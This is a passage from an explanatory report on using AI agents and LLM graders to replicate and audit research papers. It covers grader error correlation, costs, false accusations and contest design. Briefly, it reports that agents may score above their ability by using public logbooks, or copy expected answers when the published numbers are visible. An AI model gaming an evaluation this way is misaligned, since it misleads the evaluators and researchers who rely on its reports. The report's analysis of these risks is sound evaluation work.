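A flag is therefore a reason to recheck a paper, and a person should confirm the error before anyone accuses the authors. Salunkhe and colleagues note that the organisers of a reproduction challenge at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning followed this rule. A language model judged the agents' work, but the organisers rechecked every claim that a paper's result was false.

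### Why more graders add little

Taking a vote among several models is a good way to reduce grading mistakes if the models make different mistakes, because the correct ones outvote the others. Adding more models changes little if they tend to be wrong about the same items.

A panel of n graders is equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent graders, where r is the average correlation between the errors of any two graders. Nine graders are equivalent to nine independent ones if r is 0, and to only one if r is 1. The formula comes from survey statistics. Averaging n equally noisy judgements divides their variance by n if their errors are independent, but correlated errors have a shared part that averaging cannot remove.

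*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this correlation for nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On RewardBench, a test in which the grader picks the better of two answers, r was 0.44. The nine graders were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44), or about two, independent graders. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of graders would be equivalent to only 1/0.44, or about 2.3.

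The main experiment used a different task, in which the models read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. On this task r was 0.39, which makes the panel equivalent to 2.2 graders. The panel was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. On RewardBench, the best single model scored 95.5% and the panel scored 92.7%.

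The models also made mistakes when they voted unanimously. All nine agreed on 319 of the sentence pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

Models from different companies still made correlated errors. The errors of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.60, higher than the 0.44 between OpenAI's two models. Asking the models to reason step by step slightly increased the average correlation.

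Some of these errors are debatable. If 45 people choose one answer and 40 choose another, nine models that pick the second have not clearly made a mistake. Kohli therefore looked separately at 179 items on which at least 80% of people agreed, and the panel was still equivalent to only 2.7 independent graders. All the tasks involved choosing from a few fixed answers, so models that grade long replication attempts may share more or fewer of their errors.

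The same formula applies to agents that repeat a study. If five agents rebuild a paper's experiment and all fail to reproduce the published number, the paper may be wrong, or all five may have misread the same sentence.

### Correcting machine grades with a human sample

More models cannot remove errors that models share, but a small number of human grades can correct for their effect on an average. Statisticians call the method prediction-powered inference. A machine grades a large set of N attempts, and both the machine and people grade a smaller set of n. The corrected estimate is:

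average machine grade over the N attempts + average of (human grade − machine grade) over the n attempts

Suppose a model grades 10,000 replication attempts and passes 62%. People and the model then both grade another 400. The model passes 240 of them and people pass 200, so the model's pass rate is ten percentage points too high. Subtracting this from 62% gives a corrected success rate of 52%.

The gain in precision over using human grades alone depends on how often the model and the human graders disagree. The standard error of the corrected estimate is the square root of var(machine) / N + var(human − machine) / n. Suppose people graded 400 attempts, and the model passed 50 that they failed and failed 10 that they passed. The standard error is then about 1.9 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for the human grades alone. People would have to grade about 670 attempts to get the same precision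 without the model.

This saving is useful but limited. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if the grader is no more capable than the model it grades, no correction method can cut the number of human grades needed by more than half. Human grading is hardest to reduce for the most advanced models, since there may be no stronger model to grade them.

The method assumes that both sets of attempts come from the same population. The simplest way to ensure this is to choose the attempts for human grading at random. Suppose half of the 10,000 attempts were on papers without code, where the model's grading is too generous by 25 points instead of ten. If people graded only attempts on papers with code, they would subtract ten points instead of the correct 17.5. Similarly, the human reviews in *MLReplicate* could not be used to correct the AI reviewers' acceptance rate, because people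 saw only the papers that the AI reviewers had accepted.

The method also treats the human grades as correct. *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* describes a test of this assumption in which PhD-level specialists checked claims from AI-written research reports in their own fields. Some of the claims had known answers, which the researchers did not reveal. Working without help, the specialists were right about only 60.8% of these. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of the task, not a lack of expertise, since checking a single claim could mean reading several long documents. A sample of hurried human grades would therefore introduce its own errors into the corrected estimate.

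### Judging research proposals

A replication can be compared with a published result, but expert opinion may be the only standard for judging a proposal that nobody has carried out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can match that opinion on AI safety research. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, and the model has to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers preferred.

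The researchers discussed their disagreements before settling on final scores, and Baig and colleagues kept only the judgements that the researchers said they were strongly confident in. Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with the resulting answers 77% of the time. This figure would probably be lower on ordinary pairs, where people have weaker opinions. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the answers 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. With only 92 pairs, the standard error is about five percentage points, so the model's result is barely distinguishable from guessing.

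A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that the test in *TASTE* allowed too few resources for a considered opinion. The answers also reflect researchers' preferences, which may have favored some proposals that would fail. Checking this would require carrying out both proposals in a pair, which is far more expensive than asking for opinions.

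## What automation does to the cost of research

The cost of a finding has three parts: producing the study, checking it, and settling any dispute that follows. In the invented mushroom study, the team pays to train and test two classifiers. Someone else pays to rewrite the code and discovers that the new method was trained for longer than the other. The team may reply that its method suits long training, and that a fair comparison should train each method for as long as its users would choose. Settling the dispute takes argument and perhaps more experiments.

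Suppose a study costs $10,000 to produce and $1,000 for an expert to check. If agents cut the cost of production to $100 and the expert still charges $1,000, the total falls from $11,000 to $1,100. Production becomes 100 times cheaper, but the whole study becomes only 10 times cheaper, and checking rises from about 9% of the total to about 91%. Making production free would save only another $100.

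*The 100x Research Institution* describes how Claude replicated and extended a study of voting by mail in under an hour, for about $10. The original study had taken months. A trained researcher then needed several days to verify Claude's work. If that took three eight-hour days at $50 an hour, verification cost $1,200, about 120 times as much as Claude's work.

### What an attempt costs

RECLAIM gives the most detailed cost figures. Salunkhe and colleagues priced each agent's tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) at list rates, and its computing at $2 per hour on an H100 chip. The 396 attempts cost $4,835, an average of $12.21 each, and computing made up 78% of the total. Only 73 attempts succeeded, so the cost came to $66 per confirmed reproduction.

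| Agent | Tokens per attempt | Computing per attempt | Successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | $0.15 | $13.51 | 27 | $50 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | $0.83 | $5.34 | 10 | $61 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | $2.39 | $8.06 | 13 | $80 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | $7.32 | $11.24 | 23 | $80 |

MiniMax-M2.7 was the cheapest agent per attempt, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the cheapest per success because it succeeded almost three times as often. Successes on demanding papers cost far more than average. On the 12 papers that needed the most computing, the four agents spent about $570 on computing and reproduced one result.

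The table leaves out the cost of grading. If the three people who checked the automated grader spent half an hour on each attempt, their time was worth $9,900 at $50 an hour, twice the cost of the attempts.

Rerunning a social science paper needs much less computing. Xu and Yang report a median of under ten minutes for papers their system ran in full, and up to about an hour for the most complex. The system spent most of that time downloading packages and running the authors' code. More thorough checks cost more. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), agents tested how far the results of ten management papers depended on the original analysts' choices. This took about three hours of agent time per paper and cost $28 to $96 in tokens, with a median of $56.

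Savings in human time are harder to establish, because few projects measure how long the same work takes without AI. *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* (2026) estimates that agents cut researchers' effort by a factor of four to six, for about $34 in fees. The researchers based the estimate of effort saved on their memory of how long similar work had taken, and they consider it a rough indication. *Large language model-enabled automated data extraction for concrete materials informatics* (2026) puts the cost of extracting data from a publication at $1.17 with GPT-4o and $7.20 by hand. The GPT-4o figure covers only tokens, and the manual figure assumes a wage of $20 an hour.

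Token prices are falling quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

Research costs will not fall as fast as token prices. Computing made up 99% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's costs in RECLAIM, so cheaper tokens would hardly have changed the total. Researchers also tend to spend the savings on stronger models and longer runs. Kohler and colleagues found that their best agent outperformed the others because it used far more tokens, which made it slower and more expensive.

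### Whether automated checking closes the gap

The opening example assumed that an expert still checks every study for $1,000. One reply is that AI can do the checking too, and the price of that is falling even faster. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott report that the lowest cost of finding half of the errors in their test fell by a factor of about 90 in a year, and the lowest cost of finding a fifth of them fell by a factor of over 400 in eight months.

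Simple automated checks now cost almost nothing. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) used a model to screen 56,800 conference papers for signs of openness, such as shared code and data. The researchers ruled out Google and OpenAI models that would have cost more than $300 for the full set, or about half a cent per paper. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) compares systems that write peer reviews. Two of them cost about 50 cents per review, and the simplest costs about two cents. By contrast, Falck and colleagues paid human researchers £150 per task to rank the Faraday agent's work against its rivals' work.

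Automated checks do not replace expert review, because verifiers can miss as many errors as they find, and even much better ones raise false alarms. It makes sense for a verifier to screen every study and for an expert to examine only those it flags. The savings depend on how many studies it flags.

The table below adds an invented screening price of $5 per study to the opening example. As before, the verifier finds 99% of flawed studies and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones.

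| Average cost per study | Before automation | Cheap production only | Screening, 10% of studies flawed | Screening, 84% flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | $10,000 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Automated screening | – | – | $5 | $5 |
| Expert checking | $1,000 | $1,000 | $144 | $840 |
| Total | $11,000 | $1,100 | $249 | $945 |

If one study in ten is flawed, the total falls by a factor of 44, so the reply is largely right. If 84% are flawed, roughly the share a verifier found among Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott's generated papers, the total falls by a factor of only 12. Screening therefore saves less expert time on the kind of research that agents now produce in bulk.

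A cheaper option for generated papers is to discard every flagged one without asking an expert. Producing and screening 1,000 papers would cost $105,000, and about 160 would survive, at a cost of about $655 per surviving paper. Discarding a sound generated paper by mistake damages nobody's reputation, but when a published paper is flagged, a person has to confirm the error first.

Some checks also need a lot of computing. *Analytic next-to-leading-order helicity cross sections for vector-boson production at finite transverse momentum* (2026) describes a particle physics calculation that researchers carried out with agents over about two months. Validating the results numerically took 410,000 hours of processor time, worth between $6,000 and $20,000, which is comparable to the list price of all the tokens the project used.

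### What stays expensive

Agents can write the code for an experiment in minutes, but the hardware still determines how long a large training run takes. RECLAIM avoids this problem by excluding any experiment that needs more than 96 hours on an H100, so its largest allowance was worth $192. Many experiments need more. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, testing one model design on The Well, a scientific machine learning benchmark, takes 960 H100-hours, or $1,920 at RECLAIM's price. At the same price, training a model on 1,000 H100s for 30 days would cost $1.44 million, and replicating that run would cost another $1.44 million.

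Agents can sometimes reduce the amount of computing needed. Schwartz and colleagues' system did this for hundreds of economics articles by using a better algorithm or rewriting inefficient code. Savings like these are less likely in large training runs, where engineers already have a strong financial reason to remove waste. Researchers can also run a smaller version of an experiment, as Faraday often did, but the result may not hold at full scale.

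New data from laboratories or people also remain expensive. *The second half of harness design* (2026) cites a project that set out to replicate 193 experiments in cancer biology. Replicating each paper cost an average of $52,574 and took 197 weeks. Only four of the experiments had public data, and none was described in enough detail to repeat without further information. Someone still had to grow the cells, though an agent might have helped to draft protocols or analyse the results.

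Language models can write test questions cheaply, but checking those questions can still require expensive human data. For *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write questions and edited passages for two reading tests, which they describe as "orders of magnitude cheaper" than paying people to write them. But to find out which questions had a clear answer, they collected 1,242 answers from people for $1,744, or about $1.40 each. They spent another $256 to have 16 researchers compare human and generated items. One member of the three-person team also read 421 generated questions and 926 edits while refining the prompts, and the published costs do not include that time. The generated items were also easier for most models, so the generated and human-written tests are not quite equivalent.

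A model can save experts time by writing the first draft. *ReplicationBench* has an extension with 58 tasks from 11 astrophysics papers. A language model proposed the tasks and specialists reviewed them. The benchmark still needed the specialists, but reviewing the tasks took them less work than writing every task themselves.

The work of settling disputes may be the hardest for automation to reduce. For example, Xu and Yang's system reran a study of vote buying in Colombia, which tests whether the size of a polling station affects how many votes people sell. Larger stations might differ from smaller ones in many other ways, so the study uses the maximum size set by the election authorities to isolate the effect of size. This works only if the maximum affects vote buying solely through the stations' actual size. The system's statistical tests showed that the maximum strongly predicts actual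 size, but in a study of this design, no test can directly confirm that the maximum doesn't affect vote buying in some other way. Political scientists have to argue about that using what they know of Colombian elections.

Cheaper checking can increase the number of disputes. Schwartz and colleagues' system flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles. At an hour per article, deciding whether the discrepancies matter would take about two years of full-time work, before any author replies. *When AI Analysts Disagree* adds that agents make mistakes, and that a result that changes under different analytical choices is not necessarily flawed. Someone has to judge whether the alternative choices were reasonable.

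### Who gains and who pays

The savings on production often go to one person and the work of checking to another. In the opening example, the author saves $9,900 per study, while the $1,000 worth of checking typically falls to a journal's referees, who are usually unpaid. If the author uses the savings to write ten studies instead of one, production costs only $1,000 in total, but the referees have $10,000 worth of checking to do.

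arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, already shows signs of this strain. On October 1, 2026, it limited each submitter to two papers a month and called the limit a stopgap in response to AI. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. Moderators were also seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, a record at the time, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

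AI may not account for the whole increase, and some of the extra papers are surely good. But arXiv had to ration submissions even though its moderators only screen papers, which takes much less work than refereeing them. The limit is also crude, because it delays a researcher with three papers whether they are good or poor.

Journals may have to change what they ask of researchers as well as how much they accept. In *Editorial Screening when Science is Cheap*, dyb summarises a working paper in which Nic Fishman and Gabriel Sekeres model researchers who pay for each test and choose which results to disclose. When tests are expensive, their cost limits how many a researcher can try before reporting one. When tests are nearly free, dyb argues, researchers should commit in advance to a whole set of analyses, and journals should audit the record of everything the researchers tried. That record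 would be longer than the paper, so the audit would probably work only if software did most of the reading.

The clearest gains are in checks that nobody would otherwise have made. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott could not afford skilled reviewers for their 1,000 generated papers. Brodeur and colleagues found that their AI-led teams reproduced only 37% of results, but suggest that even this could be useful where human review is too expensive. Xu and Yang expect cheaper reruns to let more journals check code before publication, which would give authors a reason to write it more carefully.

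Researchers who study statistical methods also benefit, because they can try a new technique on hundreds of published datasets. Xu and Yang's team had spent about four years collecting and reanalysing 67 studies by hand, and their system processed those and 25 more within days. This comparison somewhat overstates the time saved, because it leaves out the time needed to build the system, which also relied on the earlier project's verified results and archived packages.

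*ReproBridge* (2026) describes reusable packages for 36 machine learning papers, which let later agents reproduce the results more cheaply and more often. Each package cost about $140 in model fees to build and saved $11 to $18 per attempt, depending on the model. A package therefore pays for itself after 8 to 13 uses, not counting computing, auditing or maintenance. That is worthwhile for a paper that many groups build on, but an author who pays for the package may see none of the savings.

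Independent evaluators of AI agents are in a weaker position, because their costs rise with the length and difficulty of the tasks. Hugging Face reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, cost about $40,000 for 21,730 attempts at tasks from nine benchmarks. Running a single agent through one benchmark can cost more than $1,000, and repeating the runs often enough for reliable results can multiply the cost by eight. Evaluators can shrink a set of ordinary test questions by a factor of 100 without changing how models rank, but agent benchmarks only by a factor of 2 to 3.5.

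Choosing agents carefully can reduce costs, because a more expensive agent often performs no better. On a benchmark of web tasks, one agent scored 40% for $1,577 and another scored 42% for $171. But an evaluator who wants to test a particular expensive model has to pay its price. Salunkhe and colleagues left Claude, GPT and Gemini out of RECLAIM because of their price, whereas the companies that make those models can test them at cost.

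## The risks of automated replication

When a replication took months, few people set out to refute a paper without good reason. An agent can now produce a refutation in an afternoon, and the original researchers may need days to show that the refutation is wrong. Easier replication also lets more people rebuild methods that are dangerous or that a company wants to keep private, and it gives AI developers a way to train agents to do research.

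### False verdicts at scale

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and alphaXiv, a site for discussing papers, invited anyone to reproduce papers from that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) with a coding agent. Entrants published each attempt as a logbook, a public record of the experiments and their results, and a language model judged it claim by claim. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 people produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers in 19 days. The judge accepted at least one claim as verified in 51% of the papers and every claim in 266 of them, and it marked at least one claim as falsified or contested in 23%.

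Entrants found some real errors, including a flawed theorem about robustness, a paper whose code used a different loss function from the one in its theory, and an evaluation distorted by padding tokens, the filler added to make texts the same length. Several authors confirmed the findings and began to correct their papers. But reviewers also overturned some of the claimed falsifications, and separate teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers.

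Hugging Face (2026) gave entrants two points for fully reproducing a claim, two for fully falsifying it, one for reproducing it at "toy" scale, and none for anything else. Giving equal points for full reproduction and full falsification helps avoid bias toward either verdict. If only confirmations had earned points, entrants would have had a reason to adjust their experiments until they got the published number, and extra points for refutations would have encouraged them to see faults that weren't there. But an honest report that the evidence was inconclusive earned nothing, so an unsure entrant did best to reach a definite verdict. Two entrants with opposite verdicts on the same claim could also both earn full points, although at least one of them was wrong.

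The judge often accepted opposite verdicts on the same claim. An unnamed commenter rebuilt the leaderboard from the public records in a reply to ProCreations, the second-place entrant. The rebuilt leaderboard showed that ProCreations had 352 logbooks, more than 18 per day of the contest, with 1,614 verified claims and 267 falsified ones. For 142 of the falsified claims, the judge had accepted another entrant's logbook that verified exactly the same claim. Across the whole contest, 405 claims from 240 papers were both verified and falsified.

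One of these claims was a mathematical result for values of a parameter, α, up to and including 2/3. One entrant tested four values between 0.1 and 0.5, found that the result held, and attributed a failure at 0.66 to slow convergence. ProCreations tested 2/3 itself and found that the result fails there. The judge accepted both logbooks because each contained evidence for its own verdict. As the commenter observed, a leaderboard verdict describes the logbook rather than the paper.

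In November 2026, Casey Handmer announced on X that an audit with Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. The announcement mentioned an index of about 150,000 papers and an audit of 50,000. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) points out that most of those 50,000 received only a shallow screening for signs such as plagiarism, retractions and text left behind by chatbots, and that this screening found very little. The 872 errors came from a closer reading of 659 papers.

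That is about 1.3 major errors per paper. When *The Economist* had 100 leading economics papers reviewed, only one in ten contained a grave error. The fields differ, but the gap suggests that the audit used a much looser definition of a major error.

Durrett is a computer scientist, so Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, looked at a few of the alleged errors. The first concerned a 2015 study of how the chemical make-up of galaxies depends on their mass. The study reported that its simulations matched observations, but according to the audit, the match relied on mixing different ways of calibrating the measurements. Torrey thought "match" was perhaps generous but supported by evidence, and did not consider it an error. The audit's proposed correction also relied on a single calibration, which astronomers generally avoid. Torrey had little reason to defend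 the original claim, since he is an author of one of the papers that criticise it.

Torrey chose papers that were already familiar, so these checks can't show what share of the 872 reported errors is false. Astrophysicists would have to check a random sample to estimate that. Still, the list was made public before anyone had done so, and an expert who read its first entry rejected it. Durrett supports using AI to correct the literature, but complains that people spent their time on the AI's errors.

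News reports can exaggerate such results further. 程 (2026) says in the headline of *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* that 99.2% of top papers have problems. That figure, from *To Err Is Human*, is the share of papers in which an AI checker flagged at least one mistake of any size. Further down, the article reports that about 31% of papers at one conference and 24% at another had a mistake that could affect how readers interpret the results.

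Kaurov and Oreskes (2025), in *AI will soon be able to audit all published research*, expect such audits to uncover some fraud and far more ordinary errors. An essay on the same subject in Rationale Magazine suggests that the public may give the findings extra weight because an AI seems impartial. The public would then give extra weight to false accusations too.

In several projects, however, people have checked the errors an AI reported and found most of them to be real. *ai checks papers for errors* (lennxa) quotes a *Nature* report on one of these projects, the Black Spatula Project, which checks papers for between 15 cents and a few dollars each. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an agent compare 87 machine learning papers with their code, then ran a second pass to try to refute each finding before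 any person saw it. *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen mathematics papers, including one by Castillo-Ramirez.

| Source | Reported errors that people checked | Share that was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| *To Err Is Human* | 316, in machine learning papers | 16.8% |
| Black Spatula Project | Number not given | About 10% |
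| Iversen and colleagues | 120, mismatches between papers and code | 1.7% |
| Castillo-Ramirez | 5, in mathematics papers | None |

The type of error probably explains much of the difference. Iversen and colleagues' agent had to cite the lines of the paper and of the code that disagreed, and about half of its findings came with a program that tests the mismatch. A reader can check such a finding in minutes, whereas "match" in the astrophysics paper was a matter of judgement. The 1.7% also leaves out findings that were true but trivial, and including them raises the share not worth reporting to 10%.

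Mathematics offers even clearer evidence, because a single counterexample refutes a theorem. Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician, describes a search for counterexamples in *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). GPT-6.1 Sol reported major errors in 39 of 656 papers (about 6%) posted between January 2025 and July 2026, but in only two of 137 (1.5%) from the following two months. At the earlier rate, it would have reported them in about eight of the later papers, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Gehrunger thinks that some authors now run an AI check and fix what it finds before they post. Alternatively, AI may have written parts of the newer papers, and errors in AI-written arguments may be harder for a model to detect.

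Even a fairly low error rate produces many false accusations when the checker covers thousands of papers. *To Err Is Human* reports an average of 4.7 mistakes in each of 2,500 papers, or nearly 12,000. If 16.8% of these reported mistakes are false alarms, that makes about 2,000 false accusations. lennxa considers false alarms a minor problem as long as the checking does more good than harm. If an AI reports 100 errors and ten are false, science still gains 90 corrections. That is a good argument for running the checker, but not for publishing its output unread, since the ten false reports would harm researchers whose papers were sound for the benefit of everyone else.

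### Why an attempt can fail

An attempt to replicate a paper can fail because the paper is wrong, or because the agent made a mistake, ran too small a test or lacked a file. In July 2026, SAI, a research-review company co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, had agents rerun the experiments in the 168 papers that ICML had selected for talks, about 0.7% of all submissions. The agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims in each of only 34 papers, and more than 80% in each of eight. 程 counts these out of 92 papers with at least five testable claims, while 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026) counts them out of 105.

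机器之心 presented these figures alongside an OpenAI researcher's complaint about exaggeration and fabrication at top conferences. 程 warned that a failure to reproduce is very different from fraud, but also wrote that 58 of the 92 papers could no longer be reproduced. In fact, those 58 are the papers in which the agents reproduced 40% of the claims or less. Some lacked important files, and others depended on software libraries that no longer worked. Four relied on AI models that their owners had withdrawn, so nobody can repeat those experiments, even if they were sound.

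Human teams run into the same obstacles. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports on 67 teams that tried to reproduce 64 articles from a leading psychology journal. The teams fully reproduced 58.2% of the articles when they started from the original authors' final dataset, but only 28.4% when they started from the raw data. The articles were the same in both cases, so the drop must come from the steps between the raw and final data, such as cleaning the data and excluding participants. A reader who saw only the lower figure would think much worse of the same research.

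Cost pushes agents towards small tests. 机器之心 puts the median cost of fully reproducing one of the ICML talk papers at about $8,900, with 17 papers above $100,000. Some entrants in the ICML contest therefore ran cheap substitutes. In *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, JIghomena gave Claude Haiku 4.5 ten mathematics problems to test a paper about splitting a language model's work between the cloud and a local device, then used the same kind of test for an unrelated paper about handling long texts. The model got 70% right the first time and 30% the second. Neither score has any bearing on the paper it was meant to test, and the difference between them shows how little ten problems can measure. JIghomena labelled both tests as toy scale and expected only partial points for them.

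Hugging Face also let entrants replace an expensive commercial model with a similar open one and still claim a full reproduction, as long as the model was not itself the paper's contribution. This made many papers affordable to test, but if the result doesn't reproduce, the cause may be the substitute model rather than a flaw in the paper.

An agent's failure to reproduce a paper is stronger evidence against the paper if the agent usually succeeds with sound ones. Suppose one paper in ten reports a result that nobody could reproduce. If the agent reproduces 93% of the other papers, a failure raises the probability that a paper's result is irreproducible from 10% to about 61%. If the agent reproduces only 15% of them, roughly the best rate in RECLAIM for papers without code, a failure raises that probability to only about 12%.

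Some failed replications reveal a problem with the paper, regardless of the agent's skill. One of the ICML papers said its method trains just 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released version trained 6.31%, about eight times as many, which anyone can confirm by counting the parameters. A second paper included a table of results from a particular AI judge, but the released code contained neither the judge nor any program that could produce the table.

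Failed replications should also become more informative as agents improve. According to an extract from *The Economist* quoted by Cowen, about half the discrepancies in Kohler and colleagues' study were due to the agents and half to the original papers, but the papers' share grew with better models.

### Repeated attempts by the same models

Repeated attempts, like repeated grades, add little if they all go wrong in the same way. The ICML contest had an average of three logbooks per paper, but they were not fully independent. The two leading entrants produced more than a tenth of all the logbooks, every entrant who tested a claim worked from the same wording of it, and a single model, GLM-5.2, judged every logbook. If that model was wrong about a certain kind of evidence, it would have misjudged all the logbooks that used it.

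Agents can also miss the same errors because they work under similar limits. Some claims in the contest failed only late in a long experiment, so short runs missed the failure. Ten agents that stop early to save compute would all verify such a claim, and so would ten agents that test α only between 0.1 and 0.5. Using models from different companies may not help much, since Kohli's nine graders from seven companies were equivalent to only about two independent ones.

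People have blind spots in common too. In the 2024 experiment by Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, the average team missed 85% of the coding errors that the organisers knew about. Agents also disagree often enough to be useful, and the 242 papers with conflicting results give human reviewers a good place to start. Agreement between agents deserves less trust, particularly if they all ran nearly the same experiment. It would be better to give each agent a different test, with one checking typical cases, another checking extreme cases, and a third doing a much longer run.

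### Hazardous and proprietary methods

Papers often leave out details that a reader would need to rebuild the method. These omissions hinder honest researchers, but also people who want to use the method to cause harm or to copy a company's product. An agent that can fill in the missing details helps all of them.

Agents still fail at replication most of the time. In RECLAIM they reproduced 10% of the papers that came without code, though the strongest models were not tested. Misuse is also less demanding than replication, because someone attacking a computer system needs only one success and does not have to match a published number. If each attempt had an independent 15% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 80% of the time. Real attempts tend to fail for the same reasons, so the true figure would be lower, but a low success rate per attempt still offers less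 protection than it seems to.

The main counterargument is that agents add little risk where authors have already released their code, as many do. Defenders can also use agents to quickly confirm a reported weakness and test a fix. In biology and chemistry, computer work is often only a small part of the task, and an agent cannot supply the laboratory or practical skill. The danger is therefore greatest for methods that exist entirely in software and whose authors deliberately withheld the code.

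Openness makes replications trustworthy, but it also makes this problem worse. *Reproducing ICML 2026*, Hugging Face's guide for agents in the contest, tells them to attempt a reproduction even if no code is available and to publish all their scripts and results. It makes no exception for papers whose authors withheld code for safety reasons. This policy suits most machine learning papers, but if a method is hazardous, the organisers would need to exclude the paper or restrict access to the logs.

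Anyone is generally free to use a method described in a published paper unless a patent covers it, so the difficulty of rebuilding a method has helped protect the company that published it. If agents remove that difficulty, some companies will probably publish less, and outsiders will have fewer of their claims to check.

Authors who have an AI check a draft before publication take a different risk, because they show unpublished work to the company that runs the model. An anonymous commenter on Gehrunger's post warned that such authors could "get buckmastered". This appears to refer to Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who says that OpenAI took up a method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies having seen that work. Authors can avoid the risk by running an open-weight model on a private machine,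 though it may find fewer errors.

### Training agents to do AI research

Replication tasks make good training material because the agent can be scored against the published result. The training of Faraday showed that this can work. The ICML contest has now produced thousands more examples, many with the commands, the output and a verdict on each claim. Hugging Face's guide describes the logbooks as "readable by humans and by the next agent that picks up the work".

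Some researchers welcome agents that can run experiments, since they could also speed up work on AI safety. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's agents, for example, reduced ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models. Others fear that the same skills will speed up the development of more powerful AI before anyone knows how to control it.

The disagreement depends partly on which kind of research would benefit more. Agents do best when they get a quick score and can improve it in small steps. Work on making models more capable often provides one, such as accuracy on a benchmark, but many safety questions do not. Training on replication may therefore help capability research more. Limiting the training to safety papers would do little to change this, because cleaning data, running experiments and finding bugs take the same skills in both fields.

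AI developers' safety frameworks, which say which abilities call for extra precautions, list the automation of AI research as a separate potential danger alongside help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model reaches the "High" level if it helps the company's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer would. The next level is a model that can carry out AI research entirely by itself, and OpenAI said it would halt development at that point until it had adequate safeguards. Anthropic and Google DeepMind set comparable thresholds in their 2025 frameworks.

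These thresholds concern a model's effect on research, but developers use scores on replication tests as evidence. *PaperBench* proposes its benchmark as a measure for all three companies' frameworks, and OpenAI reported results on a ten-paper version in its GPT-5.2 system card. An agent that gives up early, as many did in RECLAIM, may score below its ability, while one that has trained on similar tasks or found a public logbook for the same paper may score above it. Each published replication therefore makes its paper less useful for measuring later models, and evaluators who want to track this ability need to keep some papers and their solutions private.

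### Protecting authors from false accusations

The simplest safeguard is to fix the target before the agent starts, as RECLAIM does. The plan should state the claim, the conditions and scale of the test, and which result would count against the paper. The wording of the claim is not enough on its own, since both entrants who tested the result about α had the same wording but chose different values. The organisers should hide the published numbers from the agent where they can, because an agent that sees the expected answer may copy it or work towards it.

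Public logs let other people find mistakes. Hugging Face's guide requires agents to record each command with its output and running time. The published verdicts were enough to reveal the 405 contradictory claims, and the logbooks showed why the two entrants disagreed about α. But Hugging Face required the full transcript of an agent's session only from entrants for two special prizes, one for the best falsification. Requiring a transcript for every falsification would be safer, since it shows what the agent tried before it reached its verdict.

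The authors should hear of an alleged error before the public does, because they may be able to supply a missing file or point out a misreading within minutes. In the contest, entrants had to publish a logbook before the judge would look at it, so an accusation was public before anyone had assessed it. Security researchers have a better custom of reporting a flaw privately to the software's maker and publishing after a fixed period, often 90 days, whether or not the maker has fixed it. Without a deadline, authors, who have an interest in defending their work, could block publication by not replying.

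Finally, a person who knows the field should confirm every alleged error. Torrey's reading of the astrophysics list shows how much this can add, and Castillo-Ramirez confirmed all five errors in the mathematics papers. This safeguard also takes the most time. In the ICML contest, 23% of 2,226 papers is about 510, and at one day per paper, confirming the errors would take an expert more than two years. By contrast, ML Reproducibility Challenge's *MLRC 2026* (2026) lists 16 accepted papers for this year's reproducibility track at NeurIPS. Organisers who cannot check every alleged error can still decline to publish the ones they have not checked.

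Too much caution is also harmful. *Position* (2025) calls for machine learning conferences to open a track for refutations and critiques, and notes that flawed papers waste the time of researchers who build on them. Such a track would let critics publish their objections and authors respond.

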